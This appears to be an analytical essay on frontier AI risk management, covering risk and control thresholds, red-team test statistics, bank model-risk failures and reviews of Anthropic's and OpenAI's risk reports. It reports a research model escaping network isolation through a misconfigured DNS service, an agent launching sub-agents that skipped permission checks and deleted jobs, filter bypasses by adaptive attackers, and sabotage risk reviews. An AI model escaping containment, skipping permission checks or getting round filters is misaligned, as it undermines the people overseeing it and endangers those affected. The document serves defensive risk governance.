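*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes using pairs of indicators to turn a risk tolerance into objectives. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable proxy for the level of a risk, such as the break-in score. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable proxy for how well controls work, such as the share of attacks they stop. Each indicator has a threshold, and if the model reaches the KRI threshold, the controls must reach the KCI threshold.

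One explicitly fictional example uses Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. If a model scores 60%, its developer must maintain level 3 on a published security scale to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in damage below 1%.

The tolerance and the two thresholds depend on one another, so setting any two determines the third. A company could in principle respond to a more capable model by strengthening its controls, but Campos and colleagues think developers have few controls that work against the gravest risks, which leaves the model's capability as the main thing they can adjust. If the controls can't reach their threshold, the developer must pause development. Executives under commercial pressure may prefer to raise the tolerance, since they can do that quickly and at no cost. This is a good reason to have the board set the tolerance, and to write it down before the model exists.

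A KCI threshold also lets a company settle how much protection it needs before debating how to provide it. The product head may care a great deal whether the company uses a filter, identity checks or human reviewers, but the board mostly needs to know what share of attacks gets past all of them.

Some kinds of protection can't yet be measured with a usable number. Once a model is plainly capable of serious harm, Campos and colleagues want positive evidence, from what they call assurance processes, that it won't cause any. In early 2025 they knew of no such process that gave strong guarantees for large language models. If a company sets a strict threshold for this evidence, nobody may be able to meet it, and under their rule the company would then have to stop.

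### A worked threshold

Suppose a developer is worried about attacks that shut down a hospital's computers for more than a week. Its board accepts at most 0.01 extra attacks of this kind per year, or one per century on average. (This tolerance is separate from the one for $100 million break-ins, and every number in the example is invented.) The risk staff estimate the extra attacks as:

expected extra severe events per year = N × d × (1 − c)

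N is the number of serious attempts per year by groups that use the model. The uplift, d, is how much the model adds to each attempt's chance of success, and c is the share of attempts that the controls stop. With 200 attempts and an uplift of 0.005, or half a percentage point, a model without controls would cause one extra attack per year (200 × 0.005 = 1). To reduce that to 0.01 per year, the controls must stop at least 99% of attempts.

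Uplift depends on how capable the model is, so the risk staff link it to the break-in score. For each range of scores, they use the highest uplift they expect, because controls that suffice for a model that completes 20 tasks may not suffice for one that completes 39.

| Break-ins completed, out of 100 | Highest uplift in the range | Extra attacks per year without controls | Share of attempts the controls must stop |
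|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.00005 | 0.01 | No minimum |
| 5 to 19 | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 20 to 39 | 0.005 | 1 | 99% |
| 40 or more | 0.05 | 10 | 99.9% |

The table shows that the number of attempts per task affects how strong the controls must be. The score of 12, from one attempt per task, requires controls that stop 90% of attacks. The score of 31, from ten attempts, requires 99%, and the score of 60, from the undisclosed internal tool, requires 99.9%. Controls that stop 98% of attacks would pass if the team reported 12 but fail if it reported 31 or 60.

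The weakest part of the table is the link between score and uplift. Campos and colleagues suggest working backwards from the harm. A panel of experts could decide, over several survey rounds, which tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points, and those tasks would become the test. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such links are still hard to establish, and a company should expect to revise them.

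The product team can meet the threshold by reducing the number of serious attempts instead of improving its filter. If it sold the model only to customers whose identity it had checked, and this cut serious attempts from 200 to 20, controls that stop 90% of attempts would be enough. The team knows its customers and can judge which option costs less. The risk staff should check that attempts have fallen and watch for outside changes that could raise them again, such as criminals using AI more.

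### What a run of clean tests can support

Next, the product team has to show that its controls stop 99% of attempts. If the controls missed 1% of attempts, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 independent tests would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So after about 300 tests without a miss, the team can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. If there is one miss, the team needs about 473 tests in total to support the same claim.

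This inference is reliable only to the extent that each test resembles an attempt as the formula defines it, which is a criminal group's whole campaign. A campaign might include a hundred different requests to the model. A filter that misses 1% of requests would let at least one through in 63% of such campaigns, if the misses are independent. To keep the miss rate for campaigns to 1%, the filter could miss only about one request in 10,000. Each test should therefore be a full campaign, in which the tester can keep trying. That is far more expensive than sending 300 prompts, so a product team will probably just send the prompts unless the policy objective rules that out.

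Tests are also rarely independent. A tester may think of 30 tricks and write each in ten ways. If the filter treats all ten versions of a trick alike, the team has in effect run 30 tests rather than 300, and a result with no misses supports only a miss rate below about 10%. In the hospital example, that rate would allow almost ten times the accepted number of attacks.

Adaptive attackers are harder to deal with because they learn which requests get through and tell others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes protections against people misusing its models for chemical and biological weapons, but the company says it can't make guarantees about "continually adaptive attackers". If somebody publishes a trick that always works, the controls stop nobody until the developer fixes the problem. In the hospital example, the model would then cause attacks at a rate of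 one per year and use up the year's tolerance in less than four days.

The usual answer is a safety margin. The risk staff could plan for 0.005 extra attacks instead of 0.01, which means stopping 99.5% of attempts and running about 600 clean campaigns. The unused half of the tolerance would cover about 44 hours per year with a general bypass open, provided attackers don't rush to use it. The staff can allow for errors in N and d by taking both from the cautious end of their estimates. They can also act earlier, for example at 15 break-ins instead of 20, since Stelling and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly.

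The size of the margin is a judgment, and no margin covers a type of attack that nobody has thought to test, so testing has to continue after the controls pass. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes continuous testing of the company's research systems, in which teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

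### Results, prescribed controls and required processes

The 99% threshold sets a required result and lets the team choose how to reach it. This works well when people can measure the result and the team knows more than the risk staff about how to achieve it. The team can also replace an old filter with a better one without a change to the rule. The drawback is that somebody has to check whether the team has met the threshold, and reviewing 600 attack campaigns takes far more skill and time than confirming that a filter is switched on.

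For some risks it is better to prescribe a control than to set an objective. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Without a rule, a research team could argue that its monitoring was good enough to permit a connection, and the risk staff would struggle to prove otherwise before something went wrong. A ban makes sense because one failure could be severe, the chance of failure is hard to measure in advance, and the control is well understood.

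Prescribed controls can fail, so a company that requires network isolation also needs to test whether it works. On September 20, 2026, a research model in training at OpenAI got past its network isolation through a misconfigured DNS service, which looks up internet addresses. The model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

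Sometimes nobody can measure the result or name a control that works, as with the risk that a model used inside the company will sabotage research. The best available rule may then be to require a process. OpenAI's models, for example, must pass a safety review before they move from research to internal use, and again before release. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" that its models won't carry out catastrophic sabotage. It prefers this to a fixed list of tests because it can't yet say which evaluations or safeguards will be adequate.

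Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. A team can follow every step of a process and still reach the wrong conclusion, so the rule needs to name someone who can reject the argument. The risk staff should also replace the argument with a measurable result when they find one.

### Two complete objectives

An objective is complete when a new head of product could read it and know what to deliver, by when, and what happens if the team doesn't deliver it. The table gives one objective for each kind of team. The product objective uses the hospital example with its safety margin, and the numbers in both columns are again invented.

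| | Product team | Research team |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every route by which customers, staff or contractors can reach the coding model | Every training run, and every test in which an unreleased model can use tools |
| Owner | Head of product | Head of research |
| Risk indicator and trigger | The model completes 20 to 39 of the hundred break-ins | The latest version in training completes 20 or more |
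| Choice of means | Left to the team | No live internet connection; otherwise left to the team |
| Control indicators | Share of attack campaigns stopped; hours per year in which a known general bypass stays open | Share of planned escape attempts that fail; time from a stop order to the model's last output |
| Thresholds | At least 99.5%, with 95% confidence; at most 40 hours | No escape in 300 varied attempts; at most 60 seconds in every drill |
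| Evidence | 600 clean campaigns by testers who did not build the controls, with full logs | Logs of all escape attempts, and monthly stop drills that the risk staff call without notice |
| Deadline | Ten working days before release, then every three months | Before a run starts, and within two days if a model reaches the trigger during a run |
| Consequence | No release until the risk staff accept the evidence | The run stops until the risk staff accept a fix |

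This objective applies only up to 39 break-ins. If a new tool takes the model to 40, the team needs controls that stop at least 99.9% of attempts, before adding any safety margin.

The research objective has a weaker basis because nobody has a good estimate of the chance that an uncontained model would do severe damage, a figure used in the formula. The 300 escape attempts can support a failure rate below 1% per attempt, but a model under training might make thousands of attempts. The objective therefore requires isolation and a fast way to stop the run. OpenAI has such a system. According to IT之家, it can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order, and it operates in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each project building its own shutdown mechanism.

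Deadlines are the part of an objective that teams most often find impossible to meet, because good controls can take longer to build than a model takes to train. Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of the work before the final training run, when developers can use past trends to predict which thresholds a model will cross and have not yet promised customers a launch date. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, encourages similar planning. Its signatories agree to define tiers of risk, describe the safeguards each tier requires, and estimate when one of their models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

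### Where the tolerance comes from

All of these thresholds depend on the board's choice of 0.01. If the board had chosen 0.1, controls that stop 90% of attempts would have been enough for the model that completes 31 break-ins. Real developers have said little about such choices, and all 12 that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining a tolerance.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews how other industries set limits on risk. Regulators look at the risks people already accept, for example when driving, copy a limit from another industry, or weigh costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied, which is perhaps why many use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year. Limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people vary far more, from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. A company could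 therefore find a precedent for almost any limit it liked, so matching another industry's limit is weak justification for choosing it.

The best-known limit comes from aviation in the United States, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers estimate this rate by combining the rates of smaller failures. An AI company can do the same, but it relies on expert guesses where aircraft engineers have failure data for many parts.

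The UK nuclear industry has a more useful structure, with two limits. A risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a principle that many industries share. With a single limit of 99%, a product team that reaches it has no reason to go further, even if getting to 99.9% would take little effort.

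The two-limit approach also makes the cost of controls explicit. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Whether that overhead is disproportionate depends on what the monitoring prevents. Critics call the proportionality principle vague. A product team could use that vagueness to reject any expensive control, so the risk staff should make the first assessment of proportionality.

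Experts disagree about how strictly a risk tolerance should bind. Campos and colleagues would stop development if a company can't keep the risk within it. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for that. They would use the tolerance to help set capability thresholds and rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. The two approaches are similar in daily work, since both give teams a test score and a required response. They differ when the estimated risk is 99% but an experienced researcher thinks the model is harmless. It seems best to treat the thresholds as binding once the company has set them, and to allow argument about the estimates only when the company is setting or revising the thresholds.

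A binding tolerance also gives people a reason to produce low estimates. Someone who wants to launch can halve the estimates of uplift and of the number of attempts, which cuts the estimated risk to a quarter, without saying anything obviously false. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving different steps of the estimate to different assessors. In the hospital example, one group could estimate N and another d, with neither group knowing what result would permit a release.

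The more basic objection is that a company has no right to decide how many attacks on hospitals the public should tolerate. The patients don't share in its profits and never agreed to the risk. Koessler and colleagues say regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. Campos and colleagues also want regulators to set the limit, as they do in aviation.

The objection is right, but for now companies still have to make the decision. A developer that releases a model with controls that stop 90% of attempts has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it wrote one down. Even the EU code leaves signatories to propose and justify their own criteria, though they must show the regulator their full framework. Outsiders can at least dispute a written tolerance and notice if the company later relaxes it. The board should consult people outside the company, publish the number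 with its reasons, and adopt any stricter limit that a regulator sets.

### When every product is within its limit

Suppose the developer offers its model through ten products, each with its own team. Each team assumes that a tenth of the attackers will use its product, so it sets N at 20 and finds that stopping 90% of attempts keeps the product within the 0.01 attacks per year that the board accepted. All ten products pass, but together they add 0.1 attacks per year, ten times the board's limit.

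Tightening controls on most of the products may achieve very little, because attackers look for the weakest one. If nine teams raise their controls to 99.5% and one stays at 90%, the total falls to about 0.015, but only if attackers stay spread across the products. If all 200 attempts move to the weakest product, the total returns to 0.1.

The tolerance therefore has to apply to the company as a whole. Campos and colleagues describe it as a budget that the company divides among the capabilities it wants to develop. US regulators moved toward this approach in their rules for rocket launches. They replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The permitted total hardly changed, but an operator with little toxic risk could now accept slightly more from debris.

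In an AI company, the risk staff are best placed to keep the budget because each product team sees only its own share. They should reserve part of it for risks that nobody has listed. Campos and colleagues also recommend a risk register, which records each risk's owner, indicators and remaining level. Their version gives the remaining level for the riskiest model. Ten products could each carry an acceptable risk but together exceed what the company will accept, so the register also needs an entry for total risk.

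The sum can also be misleading. Ten products that use the same filter will all fail on the same day if someone finds a bypass, whereas products with different filters probably won't. Someone might also plan an attack with one product and write the code with another, even though neither is dangerous enough alone to trigger an objective. The risk staff should test likely combinations and know which controls the products share. The period a limit covers matters too, because a limit of 0.01 per release allows a total of 0.06 for a company that releases six models, not counting older models still on sale.

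### Risk measured against competitors' models

The risks that different companies take can add up in the same way, but nobody keeps a budget for the total. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a GovAI analysis, found that at least six of the 13 organizations with published safety frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. In practice, a developer might weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones.

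This is defensible, because if an equally capable model is available without a filter, attackers can use that one, and a strict filter elsewhere mostly inconveniences honest customers. Anthropic makes a broader version of the argument. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks below acceptable levels. The February 2026 revision separated what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen.

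The change is less abrupt than it looks. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the revision, says earlier versions of the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

In the hospital formula, the required share of stopped attempts depends heavily on what the model is compared with. Suppose the uplift is 0.005 compared with having no AI model, but only 0.0005 compared with using a rival's unprotected model. Switching from the first comparison to the second lowers the required share from 99% to 90%, although the model, the attackers and the hospitals are the same.

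The lower requirement is safe only if the developer knows that the rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that developers struggle to establish how capable even their own models are, or how strong their own safeguards are. Attackers also have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both.

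The argument is weaker still for other harms. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice, the number of people harmed grows with the number who use such chatbots, whatever its competitors do. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%.

The larger danger is that developers lower their standards together. Suppose five developers share the 200 attempts on hospitals, and each stops 99%. One relaxes to 90%, and the others follow because attackers now have an easier option. The expected number of extra attacks rises from 0.01 to 0.1 per year. Each follower can say, fairly truthfully, that its decision made little difference. Williams and colleagues also describe a slower version, in which many small relaxations add up without anyone noticing. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower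 its standards because a competitor had killed more people.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has some protection against this. The company may adjust its safeguards only if it rigorously confirms the rival's lapse, judges that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces it, and stays more protective than the rival. The last condition prevents developers from repeatedly undercutting one another, but all of them could still drop to just above the level of the least protective developer. OpenAI may also drop the clause when it rewrites the framework. The clause in Anthropic's 2025 policy relied on the added risk being small. It promised public acknowledgement and a push for regulation, but set no minimum level of protection relative to the rival's.

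A fixed baseline would solve much of the problem. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic suggests measuring a model's effect against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so a rival's careless release in 2026 can't lower the standard. A developer can still report how much risk it adds to today's world. According to GovAI, Anthropic's risk reports do this alongside overall risk. But the developer should use the fixed baseline to set the share of attempts that must be stopped. Executives who want to relax that requirement because of a competitor should have to ask the board, and give it test results for the competitor's model and an estimate of total risk if every other developer did the same.

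## Checking the teams' measurements and controls

In the invented example, a model that completes 31 of the hundred break-ins needs controls that stop 99% of attempts. The research team reports the first figure and the product team reports the second. Both teams want to launch, so the risk staff have to decide how much to trust their figures. The best evidence comes from banks, which have faced the same problem for longer and have better records.

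### What happens when banks measure their own risk

International rules let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. Capital is expensive, so a bank that reports less risk saves money.

*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compared banks' trading losses with the value-at-risk (VaR) they reported. VaR here means the loss a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, so a bank that reports it accurately should exceed it about 0.6 times in a quarter of about 63 trading days. After a bank's equity capital fell, which made saving capital more valuable, its losses exceeded its reported VaR substantially more often in the next quarter. The effect was strongest at banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under stress.

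Behn, Haselmann and Vig found something similar for loans in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a 2016 working paper. German banks moved their loan portfolios to model-based rules in stages, so the same bank could have some loans under the new rules and some under the old. The default rates that banks estimated for the new rules were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the actual rates. Loans made under the new rules defaulted more often, although they had lower capital requirements. The banks also charged more interest on them, which suggests that somebody in the bank knew they were riskier than the official estimate showed.

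Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared banks' risk estimates without waiting for defaults. They looked at loans that several banks had made jointly to one company, so every bank was estimating the same borrower's chance of default. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. Across a portfolio, the difference could reach one percentage point.

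An unexpected recession could explain why many banks' forecasts were too low, but not why a bank short of capital rates the same borrower as safer than its partners do. The studies don't show that anybody lied. A modeler can use data from calmer years or drop a few odd cases, and sincerely believe each choice is right.

The size of the bias won't carry over to AI companies, whose researchers gain from launches rather than capital relief. It could be larger, because a bank knows that losses will eventually expose a bad estimate, whereas a developer that underestimates the chance of a rare catastrophe will probably never find out.

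### Effective challenge

Bank supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for the kind of review that should catch such errors. The phrase comes from SR 11-7, a 2011 letter on model risk from the Federal Reserve and the OCC. The agencies wanted critical analysis by objective, informed people, which they thought depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced that letter. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the idea and calls for much the same qualities: expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get changes made.

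A "model" in this guidance is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as a formula for predicting defaults. The supervisors exclude generative and agentic AI, which they consider too new and fast-changing. The exclusion has a limited effect on an AI developer, because its risk staff mainly need to validate the method that turns break-in results into a required level of protection. That method is an ordinary quantitative model, even though it measures a language model.

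The 2026 guidance is not binding, and supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it. In the Federal Reserve's view, the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review, not on how the bank organizes its risk function. This is a fair correction, because putting a reviewer in a separate department doesn't help if the reviewer can't follow the method. But a reviewer who wants the same answer as the builder is likely to be less rigorous, and under the guidance banks should still watch for conflicts of interest between reviewers and builders.

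### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase had a separate group to review its models in 2012, but still lost at least $6.2 billion on trades that one of those models had made look safer. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes the case. The title refers to the "London Whale", the market's nickname for a trader in the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. The office had built a huge portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts.

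In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over the bank-wide limit for four days. Senior managers approved a temporary increase. Meanwhile the office was pressing for approval of a new VaR model that one of its own analysts had developed. Its staff argued that the old model overstated the risk. The bank's Model Review Group approved the new one at the end of January, and the office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. That ended the breach and gave the traders room to buy more. The portfolio's face value grew from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion by the end of March.

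Part of the fall in the VaR came from a spreadsheet error. The bank's inquiry, which the subcommittee drew on, found that staff copied data by hand into a series of spreadsheets to calculate the VaR. The analyst had intended one formula to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 4 to 6, the formula gave 2/10, or 20%, instead of 2/5, or 40%. The error probably halved the model's estimate of volatility and so lowered the VaR.

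The reviewers knew about the manual spreadsheets and approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process, which it never finished doing. They asked for only limited back-testing (comparing past forecasts with actual results) and did not analyze it closely enough. They were also under pressure to finish quickly. In May the bank went back to the old model and corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

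Another of the bank's measures had given a much better warning. Early in the year, it indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion over twelve months. The office's chief market risk officer dismissed the result as garbage.

A reviewer could have been suspicious without the mathematics needed to find the faulty formula. A unit over its limit had asked for a new way of measuring its risk, and the new method halved the figure. Everyone involved could see the drop, but they treated it as a benefit of the new model when they should have asked which positions had become safer and why. If a research team proposes a change to the break-in test that would lower the score from 31 to 15, the risk staff should ask what has become safer and why before they look at any code.

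### A checking procedure

The risk staff can turn these lessons into a fixed series of checks. The table shows one such series for the break-in test and the filter, with invented details.

| Check | When | What the risk staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the method | Before the team runs the test | Compare the plan with the standard, and work a small case by hand |
| Rerun | After the team files its results | Repeat 20 tasks of their own choosing |
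| Comparison with outcomes | Every three months | Compare the team's written forecasts with incidents and outside tests |
| Coverage | Before release, then weekly | Send test requests through every route to the model, and confirm that the filter blocks and records them |
| Written opinion | Before the release decision | State what they accept, what they dispute and what evidence would settle it |

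Working through a small case by hand would have caught the faulty formula at JPMorgan. The review should come before the test because afterwards everyone knows which method gives the convenient answer. The Federal Reserve expects validation before first use in most cases, but allows a bank with an urgent need to start earlier if it tells users about the limitations and restricts the model or monitors it more closely. An AI company should be wary of copying this exception, because most launches feel urgent to the people working on them.

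Rerunning part of a test takes little work and catches a fair number of errors. Suppose the team has recorded five of the hundred results wrongly. If the risk staff rerun 20 tasks at random, they have about a 68% chance of including at least one of the five. They should choose the tasks after the team has filed its results, so that nobody can take special care with those 20. Models vary from one run to the next, so a different result doesn't prove an error, and somebody also has to read the original log. If the team's setup made the score too low, a rerun with the same setup will too, so a few of the reruns should use extra computing power and any tool the team left out.

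Comparing forecasts with outcomes is harder for an AI company than for a bank. A bank gets a new result every trading day, but an AI company can't wait for attacks on hospitals to find out whether its estimate of 0.01 per year was right. It can, however, check the smaller forecasts behind that estimate. If the product team predicts that its monitor will catch 80% of attack requests, the risk staff can plant 200 such requests in ordinary traffic. If the monitor catches 130 of them, its true rate is probably between 58% and 71%, and the team's forecast was too optimistic. A team whose forecasts repeatedly understate risk should have to use wider safety margins.

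The Federal Reserve recommends this kind of outcomes analysis even for models that rest largely on expert judgment, to test that judgment. It would suit uplift estimates, which come from expert panels. The risk staff could ask each expert to predict the result of the next uplift study before it starts, then give more weight to the estimates of those who predict accurately.

A written opinion matters because spoken doubts tend not to reach the board. It also protects the reviewer, who can later show what she objected to and what answer she got. The opinion needs to separate the conclusion from the evidence. It is useful for a director to read "I agree that the model is safe to release, but this test does not show it", and a reviewer cannot record that on a form with only "approve" and "reject" boxes.

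### Anthropic's filter gap

A filter can pass every quality test and still offer no protection for traffic that never reaches it. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters had such a gap for eleven months, starting when the company first deployed models with them in May 2025. The filters missed all traffic through the platforms where contractors talk to the company's models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's account of the August risk report, about 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with a model.

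Outside vendors had vetted the people who tested Anthropic's models for weaknesses, and Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have screened out even attackers with limited resources. It writes that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job as a tester.

The cause was a software flag meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filter would have flagged. A reviewer who looked for flagged conversations from the contractors would have found none, and might easily have concluded that there had been nothing to flag.

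Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, published while the gap was open, listed the filters among the company's protections, along with bug bounties and other attack exercises to test them, and manual vetting of users who had exemptions from them. All of these could work as described and still miss the gap. A bug bounty pays people to get through the filter, so it tests places where the filter runs. And 50,000 contractors were in effect exempt, but nobody had formally granted them an exemption, so the vetting could miss them.

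After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message the contractors and other users of the platforms had sent in the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read those 62 conversations, plus 30 picked at random from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

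Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This is plausible, but thezvi disputes the general assumption that short conversations are of little use, because a group stuck on one specific problem might need only one good answer. The search's miss rate is also unknown unless someone measured it. The company can use the attack exercises to measure it, since it knows that those people were trying to get dangerous answers and can count how many of their conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

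The company has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and says that the discovery makes other unknown gaps more likely. Its report gives some support for this. thezvi notes that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing. In another case, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led it to start further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the deletion, not the monitoring, alerted people to the problem.

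Where monitoring exists, it may cover only a small share of activity. rud.is reports that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher misalignment rating all happened in a category of traffic where the company checked 0.2%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company later extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most capable models as agents. It is also building controls to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

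### How much a small gap costs

In the hospital example, the controls may miss at most 1% of attempts. Suppose the product team has a filter that misses exactly 1%, and a forgotten route carries 2% of traffic past it. If attackers use the routes in the same proportions as everyone else, the total miss rate is:

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0298

That is about 3%, three times the limit, even though the filter itself works as promised. The expected number of extra attacks rises from 0.01 to about 0.03 per year. The true figure could be much higher if attackers find the open route.

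Improving the filter barely helps. Even a perfect filter would leave a miss rate of 2%, because traffic on the forgotten route doesn't pass through it. If the filter misses 0.5% of the traffic it checks, the team stays within the limit only if at most about 0.5% of all traffic bypasses it. At these rates, finding one forgotten route reduces misses more than months of work on the filter would.

The risk staff shouldn't rely only on the product team for the standard's list of routes to the model. Billing records, access keys and network logs will often reveal routes that nobody remembers, such as a contractor platform or an old test server. For each route, the risk staff can send a harmless phrase that the filter is set to block, then check that it was blocked and that the block appears in the log. They should also look for routes where the filter never triggers. If one in a thousand customer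 conversations triggers it, and a route has a million conversations and no triggers, the filter or its log is almost certainly broken on that route. Blocking and recording should have separate switches, so that if someone turns one off, the other keeps running and the risk staff can detect the change.

### What reviewers made of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has had its assessments of AI sabotage reviewed inside and outside the company. Its Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments, and METR, an outside organization, reviewed a pilot report in 2025. Anthropic (2025) gave both reviewers the passages it had removed from the public version, asked whether removing them was appropriate, and edited the report after receiving their responses. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the claim that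 the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

Anthropic published both reviews next to the report. Its authors largely agreed with the reviews and listed some improvements in an appendix, but did not endorse every concern. They thought more time would have resolved some disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting. This seems right, since having to wait for consensus gives each side a reason to soften its position.

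METR's later reviews show what outside access can involve. To review the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used its own measurements of the model and confidential material from Anthropic. According to METR, the company supplied five redacted passages and a draft of the internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR reviewed the February 11 version and a revised version of March 3, and published both reviews with an appendix on the differences. This practice is worth copying inside a company, because if a team fixes its report after a reviewer objects and only the final approval is kept, the board never learns that the first draft was wrong.

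METR was more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report. Based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research in any field was very low. METR found that the survey provided little evidence either way because it had too few participants, its answer options were too coarse, and its framing could have influenced the replies. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic's summary had counted one missing reply as a "no". The company's argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

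METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested that the model was not capable enough and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. A lack of public reports would mean very little for an internal model such as Model 2, because outsiders don't use it.

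These two reviews of early 2026 concerned sabotage and automated research, so neither covered the filters for biological weapons. A fuller review probably would not have found the gap. The February report was wrong about something its writers had not thought to check, and a reviewer who reads a document and asks good questions about it will mostly learn what the writers know. To find the gap, someone had to log in as a contractor and send a test message.

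### What a reviewer can check without the builders' expertise

Anyone with the raw answers could have found the missing survey reply by counting them, without knowing anything about machine learning. Many other important faults can also be found without that knowledge. A careful person with access to the records can find out whether the team changed the test after seeing a score, whether the denominator includes the crashed tasks, whether the tested version is the one going on sale, and whether the filter runs on every route.

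Judging whether a test brought out the most a model can do is much harder. Checking the team's arithmetic would not reveal the undisclosed internal tool, and a reviewer who has never built an agent may not understand a log well enough to see that the model nearly succeeded. The Federal Reserve says more generally that a meaningful critique requires technical knowledge.

One remedy is to borrow the expertise briefly. A researcher from another project could spend three days trying to beat the reported score. The company could also offer a reward to any employee who raises it by more than ten tasks within a fixed computing budget, so that the person who knows about the tool has a reason to mention it. Outsiders can be very good at this kind of work. According to thezvi's reading of the August report, the UK's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new ways around Anthropic's filters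 than the company's other methods were.

Borrowed experts have their own blind spots, particularly about which harms to consider. Researchers trained in the same company may all assume that attackers work the way they would. A former hospital administrator may know nothing about elicitation but could tell them that the hospital's backups run on the same network as its main systems, and that losing them would extend a two-day outage to a month.

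### AI models as reviewers

Anthropic already uses its models to monitor other models and to review code. For the August report, it also gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the company's internal messages, documents and code, and had it check whether a draft misrepresented, left out or needlessly redacted what the company knew. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes.

Mythos 5 rated the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, and noted its own conflict of interest as a Claude model. It also made some serious criticisms. It said one part was more reassuring than the full record supported, because a mechanism for keeping data out of training had failed repeatedly and some tests had leaked into the training data. It also said Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that it could have described in less specific terms. The review revealed that senior staff had disagreed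 about whether to raise the risk level. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not take the time to address them fully in the report.

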